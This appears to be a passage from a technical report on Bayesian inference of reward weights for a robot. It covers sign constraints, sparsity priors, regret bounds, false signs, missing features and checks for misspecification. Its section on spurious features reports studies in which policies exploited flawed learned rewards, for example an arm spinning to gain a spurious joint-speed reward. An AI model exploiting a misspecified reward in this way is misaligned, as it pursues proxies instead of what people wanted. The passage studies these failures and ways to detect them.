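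A comparison has two possible answers, so it provides at most one bit on average. It provides a full bit only if the answer is error-free and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. Noisy answers provide much less. With a standard normal prior on the clearance weight and β = 1, comparing two routes that differ by one unit of clearance provides 0.14 bits on average. Independent answers together provide no more than the sum of what each would provide alone, so gaining a full bit takes at least eight such comparisons. Matching twenty known signs, at one bit each, would take at least twenty perfect comparisons or nearly 150 noisy ones. This equivalence is only rough, because a bit about a weight's size cannot replace a bit about its sign.

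### How long a correct sign keeps helping

The sign of a weight is about 97.7% certain once its estimate is two standard errors from zero. For a small weight w, this takes roughly 16/w² comparisons, which is 400 for a weight of 0.2 and 6,400 for a weight of 0.05. After that, a correct sign constraint has almost no effect on the posterior.

Under a flat prior over positive values, the posterior mean gains the most accuracy when the true weight is about one standard error above zero, where the constraint lowers the average squared error by 41%. The reduction is 29% at two standard errors and 2% at four. There is no reduction when the true weight is exactly zero, because the constraint removes negative errors but makes positive ones larger, and the two effects cancel exactly. The constraint does not enlarge positive errors in the most probable weight, so it halves that estimate's average squared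 error when the true weight is zero.

The data also never determine the sign of a weight whose true value is zero. Under a flat prior, the posterior probability that the weight is positive is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, however many comparisons people make. Constraining the sign therefore keeps changing the posterior's shape, by 1.44 bits on average, while the constrained and unconstrained posteriors narrow at the same rate. Compared with a symmetric prior, constraining the sign of an irrelevant feature's weight makes predictions worse, adding 0.44 bits of loss on average over the whole sequence of comparisons.

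Knowing a weight's sign remains fully informative in a direction without data. If floor colour never varied, the probability that its weight is positive stays at one half, so knowing the sign still provides one full bit of information. Signs can also limit a direction that involves several features. In the earlier example of clearance and corridor width, the data determined only the sum of the two weights, at about 2. Without signs, weights of 100 and −98 fit as well as 1 and 1. If both must be positive, each lies between 0 and about 2. More comparisons make the estimate of the sum more precise but don't show how it is divided between the weights. Positive signs no longer give the weights an upper limit if the data determine only their difference, because 102 and 100 then fit as well as 2 and 0.

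### Rates for sparse weights

Sparsity can change how the error grows with the number of features. In linear regression with normal noise and no sparsity, each of the k weights contributes about 1/n to the total squared error, so the total is of order k/n. Suppose instead that only s weights are non-zero, where s is now the number of relevant features rather than a standard error. The best achievable order is then s log(k/s)/n. In *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors*, Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart (2014) prove that with spike-and-slab priors the whole posterior reaches s log(k)/n, which is nearly as good.

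With k = 100 and s = 5, these expressions are 100/n, 15/n and 23/n. Sparsity therefore reduces the data needed for a given error by a factor of roughly four to seven, apart from constants that the theorem does not specify. If the five relevant features were already known, the error would be of order 5/n. The rest of the error comes from having to find them among about 75 million possible sets of five, a number whose natural logarithm is about 18. The reduction is larger with 1,000 features, where the order without sparsity rises to 1,000/n and the best sparse order rises only to 26/n.

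The first of the theorem's two main conditions is that the prior on the number of relevant features falls steeply: each additional feature must lower the probability by a factor that is a power of k. A Beta(1, b) prior on the share of relevant features satisfies this if b = k^u for some u > 1, but the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), does not. Van Erven and Szabo cite results showing that a fixed inclusion probability of 1/k is too small: it gives a nearly optimal rate, but the posterior is so narrow that its credible regions eventually almost never contain the truth.

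The second condition is that no small group of features in the data varies so similarly that sizeable weights on them can cancel out. This holds if all pairwise correlations are below some constant divided by s, a bound that clearance and corridor width would violate. When the correlations are below this bound, the posterior finds every weight above a multiple of √(log k/n), but any method may miss smaller ones.

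With suitable heavy-tailed slabs, Castillo and colleagues obtain nearly the same rate for the predicted outcomes with no condition on the features. The robot could therefore rank routes like those in its data well without knowing whether clearance or corridor width matters. Its ranking could fail in a building where the two no longer vary together.

### Why the Laplace posterior lags behind its peak

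The most probable weights under a Laplace prior are the lasso estimate, which achieves nearly the best rate for sparse weights. Castillo and colleagues show that the full posterior concentrates around the true weights more slowly. Their theorem covers the simplest case, in which each weight has one observation with a noise variance of 1 and every true weight is zero. The usual rate parameter for the lasso is λ = √(2 ln k). Because λ also applies to the relevant weights, it cannot be large enough to concentrate the posterior distributions of the irrelevant weights at zero.

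Each irrelevant weight then keeps a variance of roughly 1/ln k. With five relevant features out of 100, the squared distance between a posterior draw and the truth is about 20, not much above the sparse rate of 15. With five out of 10,000, it is about 1,000, against a sparse rate of 38. The problem is therefore mild for a typical hand-written list of features but severe for a very long one.

This spread matters less for a robot that only needs the posterior mean, since averaging removes most of it. In the same calculation, the squared error of the mean is about 3 for 100 features and 90 for 10,000. The spread matters more for a cautious planner, or for anyone who uses the posterior to judge uncertainty. *Conditions for Posterior Contraction in the Sparse Normal Means Problem* (2015) explains that credible sets are only useful if the whole posterior concentrates as fast as its centre approaches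 the truth.

Some continuous priors do reach the sparse rate. According to the review *Bayesian inference in high-dimensional models* (2021), the horseshoe does, and so does the Dirichlet-Laplace prior if the true weights are not too large. Even Laplace priors can do well under other definitions of sparsity. *Rates of contraction of posterior distributions based on p-exponential priors* (2018) attributes the failure above to excessive posterior variance, but obtains optimal or nearly optimal rates for certain functions by giving each successive component a narrower Laplace prior.

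### Regret bounds for comparisons

The regression theorems assume normal noise, whereas comparisons have yes-or-no answers. *Risk and Regret of Hierarchical Bayesian Learners* (Huggins and Tenenbaum, 2015) gives bounds that cover logistic regression, and therefore the Bradley-Terry model. The learner again predicts each answer, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual answer. Its regret is its total loss minus that of a fixed w chosen in hindsight. The bounds hold for any sequence of answers, even if people do not follow the Bradley-Terry model.

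Scale the features so that Δ never has a length above one, and set β = 1. For a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the regret after n comparisons is at most

|w|²/(2σ²) + (k/2) ln(1 + nσ²/(2k)).

For a spike-and-slab prior with the same normal slab and a fixed inclusion probability q, it is at most

|w|²/(2σ²) + s ln(1/q) + (k − s) ln(1/(1 − q)) + (s/2) ln(1 + nσ²/(2s)).

The coefficient of the growing logarithm scales with the total number of features in the first bound, but only with the number of relevant features in the second. The table converts both bounds to bits for 1,000 comparisons, with five relevant weights of size 10 and σ = 10. The weights are large because the entries of Δ must be small when Δ is short and has many of them. Guessing 50-50 every time would give a loss of 1,000 bits.

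| Prior | Regret bound, 100 features | Regret bound, 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 452 | 2,840 |
| Spike-and-slab, q = ½ | 137 | 1,037 |
| Spike-and-slab, q = 5/k | 65 | 82 |

With q = ½, each additional irrelevant feature raises the bound by one bit. Huggins and Tenenbaum therefore strongly advise against a fixed q and recommend lowering it in proportion to 1/k. In this example, replacing the slab with a positive one would lower the bound by at most about five bits, one for each relevant feature. When only a few features in a long list are relevant, knowing that most are irrelevant helps prediction more than knowing the signs of the relevant ones.

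These are upper bounds, so the actual regret under the normal prior may be lower. Huggins and Tenenbaum suspect that regret under a Laplace prior also grows linearly with k, but they could not prove a matching lower bound. Low regret does not guarantee accurate weights, because the weight of a feature that never differs between the routes has no effect on any prediction.

### When known signs act like a sparsity penalty

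Sign constraints alone can sometimes achieve the sparse rate. *Sign-constrained least squares estimation for high-dimensional regression* (Meinshausen, 2012) and *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models* (Slawski and Hein, 2012) independently studied the non-negative weights that minimize squared error without a penalty. With normal noise, these are the most probable weights under a flat prior on the positive orthant.

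The effect is easiest to see when k standardised features all have the same correlation ρ with one another. The average squared prediction from weights w is then

(1 − ρ)(w₁² + … + wₖ²) + ρ(w₁ + … + wₖ)².

Large weights of opposite sign can cancel in the second term. If no weights are negative, their sum is the L1 norm, so putting weight on many irrelevant features changes the predictions noticeably. The fit itself therefore penalises the squared L1 norm.

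Slawski and Hein prove a general version for data in which no weighted average of the features comes close to zero. Under a further condition on groups of relevant features, the squared error is of order s log k/n, as for the lasso. Meinshausen bounds the sum of the absolute errors by a multiple of s√(log k/n) if the relevant weights are not too small. His sign condition holds if all the oriented features are clearly positively correlated. In 1,000 simulated networks, he used non-negative weights to locate faulty nodes from losses measured at the edge. The method generally found fewer of them when he added an explicit L1 limit.

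The effect vanishes when the features are uncorrelated. Slawski and Hein show that, in this case, if every true weight is zero, half the estimates are still positive on average and the squared prediction error is again of order k/n. Adding a negated copy of every feature also leaves the constraint with no effect, as it did in the game between learner and opponent.

Comparisons of routes will often fail the correlation condition, which requires that the entries of Δ tend to have the same sign. If roomier routes are usually slower, the entries for clearance and speed usually have opposite signs. This is the earlier case in which the data determine a difference between weights, and the signs set no limit. Pairs in which one route has more of every oriented feature do meet the condition, but the signs already determine which of those routes is better, so only the frequency of people's mistakes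 provides information about the weights.

The theorems also concern the best-fitting weights, not the posterior mean. Under the flat positive prior, with k irrelevant features that share a common correlation ρ and a noise variance of 1, the posterior weights sum to about √(k/(ρn)) by a rough calculation. This is much better than with uncorrelated features, where the sum grows in proportion to k, but still far from the sparse rate. Sign priors are therefore not a reliable substitute for a sparsity prior in a Bayesian design.

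### From regression to demonstrations

The calculations in bits use only Bayes' rule, so they also hold for demonstrations. The maximum information per observation is higher, because a choice among five actions can provide up to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, but a predictable choice provides very little.

The regression theorems and regret bounds are harder to apply to demonstrations because they treat the features of each observation as fixed. In a demonstration, the features are the discounted feature totals that follow each action, and these stay fixed only while changes in w leave the optimal policy unchanged. Within that range, the Boltzmann model is a logistic model with several options. Where the optimal policy changes, the totals jump, which puts a kink in the log-likelihood and can give it several peaks. This violates the smoothness assumption behind the regret bounds. Once the data have ruled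 out the other peaks, the regression results should be a reasonable guide to what happens near the true weights.

Demonstrations also make the conditions on the data harder to meet, because the demonstrator chooses the routes. Designers can choose pairs of routes in which the features vary separately, but a good demonstrator may keep several features within a narrow range.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a rate for linear rewards that allows for planning. It uses a model closely related to the Boltzmann model, in which the person maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. With n demonstrated trajectories, the squared error of the estimated weights is of order 1/n. The mismatch between the learned and demonstrated behaviour, minus the mismatch that would remain under the best allowed reward, is also of order 1/n. Earlier guarantees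 for this excess mismatch were of order 1/√n, so reducing the bound tenfold required a hundred times as many trajectories instead of ten times as many.

The theorem weights error in each direction of weight space by how sharply the fit worsens in that direction. Errors that do not affect behaviour count as zero, so the theorem does not assume that the demonstrations cover every state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that, up to logarithmic factors, no method's error can shrink faster than 1/n when the model is correct and actions have deterministic outcomes. If every true weight is strictly positive, a correct sign constraint can therefore reduce the constant multiplying 1/n but cannot improve the exponent of n. These results do not show how large the reduction would be, because their method returns a single estimate and uses neither a sparsity prior nor sign constraints.

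For a full posterior, the available guarantee is weaker. In *KD-BIRL*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) consider a new task with few demonstrations, alongside training tasks whose rewards are known. They estimate the likelihood by kernel density estimation instead of computing Q⋆. An action gets a higher probability if similar actions were common under similar training rewards. They prove that as the demonstrations and training data both grow without limit, the posterior puts nearly all its probability on rewards that predict almost the same behaviour as the true one. They describe this as the first guarantee of posterior concentration in Bayesian IRL.

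The theorem requires a bounded set of rewards, training rewards that cover it well, and a prior that gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the true reward. Correct sign constraints, Laplace priors and spike-and-slab priors can all meet the last requirement, so it gives no reason to prefer one to another. A supporting lemma also assumes a twice-differentiable prior density, which rules out a point mass, a kink or a hard cut-off at zero. This assumption is used for the kernel estimate and may not be essential to concentration. Mandyam and colleagues note that they prove concentration but not a rate.

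Their experiments include a simulated sepsis treatment task with four different true rewards. With fewer than 1,000 demonstrated steps, their method lost about as much reward as a variational method, or less. Giving the variational method a normal prior fitted to the training rewards made its results more variable. This comparison does not test coarse knowledge, because the prior was broad and did not encode signs or sparsity, and the two methods used different likelihoods.

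None of these works proves a concentration rate for the full posterior from demonstrations, with or without known signs. None of them proves that a spike-and-slab prior reduces the number of demonstrations needed from order k to order s log k, either. The regression results make this reduction plausible, provided the demonstrations vary the relevant features separately enough to tell them apart.

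## False signs, missing features and features that never varied

A false hard sign constraint rules out the true weights, so the posterior can never concentrate on them. If the designers leave out a feature that matters, the model doesn't contain the true reward, whatever the prior. If a listed feature never varied in the data, the prior alone determines how the robot treats it.

### A false hard sign

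Suppose the delivery robot moves to an office where people take their parcels from it as it passes, so they prefer it to come close. In 81 comparisons of routes that differ by one unit of clearance, people choose the roomier route 22 times. The estimated clearance weight is then about −1, with a standard error of 0.25. If the designers still require a positive weight, with a flat prior over positive values, the earlier formulas have m/s = −4 and r = 4.226. This gives

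mean = −1 + 0.25 × 4.226 ≈ 0.06 and standard deviation = 0.25 × √(1 − 4.226 × 0.226) ≈ 0.05.

The central 95% interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.20. Anyone who saw only this posterior would think that people mildly like clearance and that the evidence was strong, because the posterior standard deviation is small, about a fifth of the standard error in the data.

More data make the problem worse, because the false model eventually has a narrower posterior than the correct one. When the estimate m lies many standard errors s below zero, the constrained posterior is close to an exponential distribution with mean s²/|m|. Since s² shrinks in proportion to 1/n, this posterior narrows around zero at the rate 1/n, while a correct model's posterior narrows around the truth at only 1/√n.

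Data easily override a soft sign prior that favors the wrong sign. Without a constraint, the probability of a positive weight is about 0.003%, or odds of 1 to 31,600. If the designer was 90% sure the weight was positive, the prior multiplies those odds by 9, which gives a probability of 0.03% and a mean weight of −1.00. If the designer was 99.9% sure, the probability is 3% and the mean is −0.97. The wrong sign would remain more probable than the right one only if the prior odds in its favor were above 31,600 to 1.

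Under a spike-and-slab prior, the false sign also makes clearance look irrelevant, as in the earlier example. At even prior odds, restricting a standard normal slab to positive weights lowers clearance's inclusion probability from 0.998 to 0.045. A soft sign prior, which puts 90% of the slab's probability on positive weights, lowers it only to 0.989.

The error can also spread to other weights. Suppose the estimated speed weight is correct, at 1 with the same standard error, and its error again has a correlation of 0.6 with the clearance weight's. Forcing the mean clearance weight up by 1.06 then raises the mean speed weight by 0.6 × 1.06 ≈ 0.63, to 1.63, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The mean speed weight is now wrong by about three standard deviations, even though the designers had its sign right.

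On routes like those in the data, the two errors partly cancel. If one route is a unit roomier and a unit slower than another, the predicted difference in reward is wrong by 1.06 − 0.63 = 0.43. If it is a unit roomier and a unit faster, the errors add up to 1.69. Predictions may therefore look acceptable for familiar routes but be badly wrong for new kinds of route.

### A missing feature

A weight estimated from the data can also have the wrong sign even when the designers' belief about it is correct. Suppose people like clearance (w₁ = 0.5) but dislike the robot blocking doorways (w₂ = −1). Roomier routes hug the walls and so block more doorways, and the designers have no feature for blocked doorways.

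Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the differences between two routes in clearance and in doorway blocking. Write

Δ₂ = δΔ₁ + e,

where δ is the slope of the line that best predicts Δ₂ from Δ₁ across the comparisons, and e is the remainder, which has no correlation with Δ₁. The true difference in reward is then

w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ = (w₁ + δw₂)Δ₁ + w₂e.

A least-squares fit to clearance alone gives a weight of w₁ + δw₂, with w₂e treated as noise. If δ = 0.8, the fitted weight is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. If the fit uses choices instead of measured rewards, the extra noise also pulls the weight slightly towards zero, to about −0.28 when both features have a standard deviation of 1 across comparisons and e is roughly normal.

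Clearance has a negative overall association with reward in this building (−0.3), but a positive weight when doorway blocking stays fixed (0.5). Designers who say that clearance helps usually mean the positive weight. But the weight in their model holds fixed only the features they listed, so if they omit doorway blocking, it measures the overall association. Conversely, a receptionist who has watched people choose tight routes may report that clearance is bad. That is a fair summary of the overall association, but it would be a false sign in a model that included doorway blocking.

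If the designers require a positive clearance weight and have plenty of data, the posterior concentrates near zero. Zero is closer than −0.3 to the true weight of 0.5, but whether it improves the robot's choices depends on the building. In a building where the slope is δ′, the best weight for a model that omits doorways is 0.5 − δ′, which is closer to zero than to −0.3 whenever δ′ is below 0.65. The constraint therefore helps where wide routes seldom block doorways, but makes predictions worse in the original building.

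The constraint also removes the clue that something is missing. With a standard error of 0.05, an estimate of −0.3 is six standard errors below zero, which should prompt the designers to ask why people seem to dislike clearance. Once the constraint is applied, the posterior mean is 0.008, and clearance looks unimportant.

A sign constraint affects the fitted weight only when a missing feature reverses that weight's sign. If the missing feature's weight w₂ were −0.5, the fitted weight would be 0.1, which has the right sign but is a fifth of the right size. If the missing feature were something people like, with w₂ = 1, the fitted weight would be 1.3. A positive sign constraint would have no effect, and the robot would attribute to clearance a benefit that comes from the missing feature.

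### Spurious features in preference learning

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied these failures in three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on someone's arm. They trained neural rewards on 52,326 comparisons labelled using the true reward, then trained policies to maximise the learned rewards.

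| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards gave higher scores to these poor policies than to the ones trained on the true reward, so policy training did not cause the failures. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Joint speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and the learned reward gave it a small positive weight. Spinning took joint speed far beyond its usual range. A weight of 0.05 is harmless when routes or movements differ by one unit of a feature, but it adds 2 to the reward when a policy gains 40 units.

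Performance in the reaching task fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant features in the input, and removing them all improved it greatly. This supports leaving out irrelevant features, but a sparsity prior might not have removed them. If the 52,326 comparisons are treated as independent, a small weight has a standard error of about 0.009, so a spike-and-slab prior would keep a spurious weight of 0.05 with near certainty. A sign constraint against rewarding joint speed would have excluded a spurious positive weight on that feature at any sample size.

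Removing irrelevant features did not help with feeding, because the main error involved a relevant one. Most training movements approached the mouth from the front, so the learned reward was higher for a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, instead of a smaller absolute distance. As a result, the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. This is another feature whose best value lies in the middle of its range but whose training data covered mostly one side.

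Tien and colleagues also left the food out of the learned reward's inputs. The policy's success rate fell from 97% to 4%, as the robot spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time even though it could not observe the food either, so the missing feature was needed to infer the reward but not to act on it. The learned reward placed too much weight on the remaining features, including joint angles irrelevant to the task, as expected from the formula for a missing feature.

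All these preferences came from simulated people, and the networks had no sign or relevance priors. The experiments therefore show how serious the problem is, but not whether those priors would remedy it.

### Duplicated and correlated features

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses "reward confusion" to mean that a learned reward depends on spurious correlations. It gives a related example from the video game CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, and agents confused running right with getting the coin. When two features always change together, the prior determines how the sum of their weights is divided between them.

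Suppose the data fix only the sum of two features' weights, at 2. A normal prior makes an even split of 1 and 1 the most probable. A Laplace prior gives equal density to all splits with no negative weight, because they have the same L1 norm. The horseshoe and spike-and-slab priors favour splits that give nearly all the weight to one feature, although the data don't show which one. By symmetry, the posterior mean is 1 for each feature under all four priors. A robot that plans with the mean therefore hedges between the two explanations, while one that plans with a single sample or a single peak may commit to the wrong one.

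Duplicates can also change the sum. The next table uses the robot's original evidence on clearance, an estimate of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.5, and shows what happens if the designers list clearance twice under two names.

| Prior on each copy's weight | Total weight, one copy | Total weight, two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Flat over positive values | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Exponential, mean 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
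| Normal, standard deviation 1.41 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Laplace, λ = 1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Spike-and-slab, even odds, standard normal slab | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Duplicate features distort the total most in absolute terms when their signs are known, because each copy's prior pushes the total in the same direction. A third copy under the flat positive prior would raise the total to 0.89. Designers who list clearance, corridor width and distance to the nearest wall, each with a positive sign, may be counting one concern three times.

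With a spike-and-slab prior, duplicates also make inclusion probabilities misleading. In the earlier example of clearance and corridor width, each feature ended up with a 53% probability of being relevant. With three such features, each would have a 38% probability, so a rule that drops every feature below 50% would drop all three, even though the probability that at least one matters would be 99%.

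Designers can avoid most of this by merging nearly identical features into one before choosing a prior, or by placing the prior on the group's total weight. If the features might not vary together in a new building, it is better to keep them separate and report the probability that the group matters as well as the probability that each feature does.

### Hazards that never appeared in the data

If a feature never varied in the recorded routes, the prior alone determines its weight. This is harmless for floor colour but can be dangerous for a hazard. Suppose no recorded route crossed a wet floor, and the robot must choose between a safe route and a shortcut across one. The shortcut gains 1 unit of reward for the time it saves, plus the unknown weight on wet floor.

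The table compares four priors on that weight. The normal distributions have a standard deviation of 5, and the spike-and-slab priors give wet floor a 2% chance of being relevant. The last column shows the average over the worst 5% of cases, which a cautious planner might use.

| Prior on the hazard's weight | Average gain from the shortcut | Average gain in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, either sign | 1.0 | −9.3 |
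| Spike-and-slab, either sign | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Half-normal, negative | −3.0 | −10.7 |
| Spike-and-slab, negative | 0.9 | −0.6 |

With the symmetric normal prior, a robot that plans with the mean takes the shortcut across the wet floor, and a cautious robot avoids it. With a spike at zero added, the cautious robot takes the shortcut too, because only 1% of cases then have a negative weight, too few to outweigh the time saved. With the negative half-normal prior, both robots avoid the wet floor. Knowing the sign therefore lets the ordinary planner avoid the floor without risk aversion, but a strong enough spike also cancels much of the sign's effect.

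Applying the 2% to a feature the data could never have tested is dangerous, even if it was a sensible estimate of the share of listed features that matter. Designers can check for features that never varied and give them a separate prior based on what they know about the hazard.

A spike also makes the robot less likely to ask about a feature. If the robot chooses the most informative comparisons, as in the method of Merker and colleagues, and the prior holds the weight on wet floor near zero, it will rate almost every question about wet floor as uninformative.

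Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, built their method around an unseen hazard. A designer writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass, and has only grass, dirt and targets in mind. The robot later meets lava. Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about the true one:

P(written reward | w) ∝ exp( β w·φ̃ ),

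where φ̃ holds the feature totals the robot would be expected to collect in the training environment if it followed the written reward. The training environment has no lava, so φ̃ contains none, and every lava weight fits the written reward equally well. A robot that took the written reward literally would drive straight through. The proposed robot draws weights from the posterior and, for each step of a route, assumes the worst of them.

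In test maps with 5% lava, this robot entered lava less often than the one that took the written reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested a harder version with no lava feature, in which the robot received 50 raw measurements of each cell. It still avoided lava when the written reward was a linear function of those measurements, but every method did much worse when a classifier first sorted the cells into the known terrain types.

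Another test used duplicated features. Two sensors gave matching terrain readings in training, so the data did not determine how to divide the weight between them. In some cells of the test maps, one sensor indicated a target and the other indicated grass. The literal robot went to those cells, while the cautious one went to a target that both sensors indicated.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot like this avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would keep away from a pot of gold. A negative sign prior on lava would let the robot distinguish lava from gold, and it could then plan with the mean and still stay out of the lava. But this works only if someone has thought of lava and given it a feature. In the version with raw measurements, a designer has no weight to attach the sign to, so the only one of these protections left is a wide symmetric prior with cautious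 planning.

Cautious planning needs a reference point too. Adding a constant to a feature doesn't change which action has the best average reward, but it can change which has the best worst case. If the designers measure features relative to one of two actions, that action scores zero under every reward, and the robot picks it unless the other is better under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring features relative to the training totals. When Brown and colleagues measured performance relative to the demonstrator in a grid experiment, the most cautious policy avoided the red cells. When they used the policy's own return instead, it took a shortcut through one red cell, because the penalty for white cells was also uncertain.

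### Equal weights with known signs

Correct signs alone can be enough to rank options fairly well. Suppose five features have true weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1 and 1.8, and a robot given only their signs, all positive, assigns each a weight of 1. If the features are independent and have equal spread, the robot's scores have a correlation of 0.82 with the true reward. If the differences between options are also roughly normal, the robot would put about 80% of pairs in the right order. That share rises to 88% if every pair of features has a correlation of 0.3.

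Equal weights do worse when features conflict. With a correlation of −0.2 between every two features, they order only 67% of pairs correctly. This case is more relevant to a planner, because after it discards routes that are worse on every feature, the remaining routes trade one feature against another. A false sign on an important feature is worse still. If the features are independent and the robot gives the last one a weight of −1, it orders 53% of pairs correctly, barely better than chance.

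Psychologists call the equal-weight rule tallying. It counts the cues that favour each option and picks the option with more. Dawes discussed such rules in 1979 in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, show that tallying with known signs is a limiting case of a sign-constrained Bayesian model. Each weight has a half-normal prior with scale η. When η is tiny, the likelihood hardly changes over the range of weights the prior allows, so the posterior almost equals the prior and every weight has a mean of about 0.80η. The choice between two options depends only on the ratios between weights, which are all 1. A very large η gives ordinary regression with a constraint on the signs.

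They also prove that a Laplace prior leads to tallying in the same limit when the signs are known. This happens because the data have no influence in that limit and the prior, though associated with sparsity, treats every feature alike.

Parpart and colleagues then tested the whole range of η on 20 datasets that earlier researchers had used to compare simple rules with regression. The task was to predict which of two items scores higher on some outcome, such as house price. An intermediate η predicted best in all 20 datasets, whatever the size of the training sample. Regression beat tallying in these tests.

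That second result differs from well-known findings in which simple rules are more accurate than regression. In the house-price data, for example, a rule that uses only the most reliable cue that distinguishes two houses was more accurate than ordinary regression after 20 training cases and less accurate after 100. Parpart and colleagues attribute the difference to the signs, because regression gets some of them wrong when it has to learn them from a small sample and avoids these errors when it is given the signs in advance. This is good evidence that correct signs are valuable and that designers should let the data adjust the sizes of the weights.

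This evidence is limited as a guide to reward inference because the outcomes were facts about the world, not people's preferences, and no planning was involved. Each cue could only favour one option, favour the other or be neutral, so the question of units did not arise. The tests also compared many values of η in hindsight, and choosing a good value beforehand is harder.

Under the half-normal prior, data cannot correct a false sign. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) describes a softer version, which adds a penalty of θ times the squared distance between the weights and those of a simple rule, such as equal weights. This penalty corresponds to a normal prior centred on the rule's weights, so strong data can still reverse any sign. A large θ reproduces the rule.

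### Checks for a false sign or a missing feature

When a constrained posterior concentrates near zero, either the sign is false, another feature is missing, or the constrained feature is irrelevant. The posterior's width helps to distinguish these cases. If the unconstrained estimate is zero, the constrained posterior has a mean of 0.80 standard errors and a standard deviation of 0.60 standard errors. In the false-sign example, these values are 0.23 and 0.22. A posterior far narrower than the data could justify suggests that the data and the constraint conflict.

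It is simpler to refit the model without the constraint and check the probability that the sign is correct. In the example, the constraint makes the data about 16,000 times less probable than under a symmetric prior, even though the prior is broad. The same calculation can be expressed as the number of bits of information the constraint adds. This number is a useful warning because it keeps growing as data accumulate only if the constraint is false, and it reaches 15 bits here. With many features, some estimates will conflict with their sign constraints by chance. If twenty irrelevant features have independent estimates, there is a 37% chance that at least one falls two or more standard errors below zero.

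Neither check shows whether the sign is false or a feature is missing. To find out, designers can collect comparisons from settings, such as different buildings, where clearance changes together with different features. If people dislike clearance itself, its fitted weight should stay near −1. If doorway blocking explains the negative weight, the weight will move towards 0.5 wherever roomier routes do not block more doorways.

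A low estimate of the rationality parameter β can also reveal a missing feature, because people's choices look random when the model lacks what they care about. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) estimate β together with the weights. They fix the length of the weight vector at one so that values of β are comparable. They asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a cup. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people avoided the laptop, β was high for the correct weights in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, β was low for every set of weights because the robot had no feature for that distance.

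The check failed for some demonstrations from a different starting position, where keeping the cup away from the body also kept it away from the laptop. The robot then inferred with high confidence that people cared about the laptop. This can happen because a missing feature can raise the estimated rationality, β, if it reinforces the listed features, although it lowers β if it works against them or varies independently. In the doorway example, with weights of 0.5 and −1, the full model has a β of 1.12 on this scale and the model without doorways only 0.28. If the missing feature instead has a weight of +1, the smaller model has a β of about 1.23, higher than the full model's.

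Accuracy on new comparisons is a weak check on a learned reward. Tien and colleagues found that a reward with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%. A more demanding test is to plan a route that maximises the learned reward and then examine that route. If its feature totals are far outside the range in the data, its predicted reward depends on extrapolation. People can then compare it with ordinary routes, which tests the part of the reward most likely to be wrong.

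### Learning less from data that do not fit

Estimating β can also limit the damage. At β = 0 the likelihood is the same for all weights, so the posterior equals the prior and the robot ignores the input. Bobu and colleagues tested an approximate version on four tasks in which people physically corrected a moving arm. Estimating β gave lower regret than fixing it in the two tasks where the correction concerned a feature the robot did not have (p = 0.001), and there was no significant difference in the other two. The 12 participants also reported less unintended learning, but they did not rate the robot as better at completing the task. When the robot ignores a correction, it avoids learning the wrong weights but also fails to learn what the person wanted, so it keeps its prior, including any false signs.

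A tempered likelihood has a similar purpose. It raises the likelihood to a power t between 0 and 1,

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w)ᵗ p(w),

which leaves its peak in place and, for a normal curve, multiplies the variance by 1/t. Lowering β, by contrast, moves the peak: halving it doubles the weights that fit best.

Tempering is useful when data contain less information than the same number of independent observations would. Tien and colleagues used 52,326 comparisons, which is the number of possible pairs among 324 trajectories, so treating the comparisons as independent would greatly overstate the evidence. Tempering does not correct the bias from a missing feature, since it widens the interval around the fitted clearance weight but leaves the weight at −0.3.

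Tempering can do harm when the prior assumes a false sign, because it gives the prior more influence. In the office example, tempering at t = ¼ raises the standard error from 0.25 to 0.5. Under the hard constraint, this moves the posterior mean from 0.06 to 0.19, further from the true value of −1. Under the 90% soft prior, it raises the probability of the wrong sign from 0.03% to 17%. Designers should therefore replace doubtful hard constraints with soft ones before tempering.
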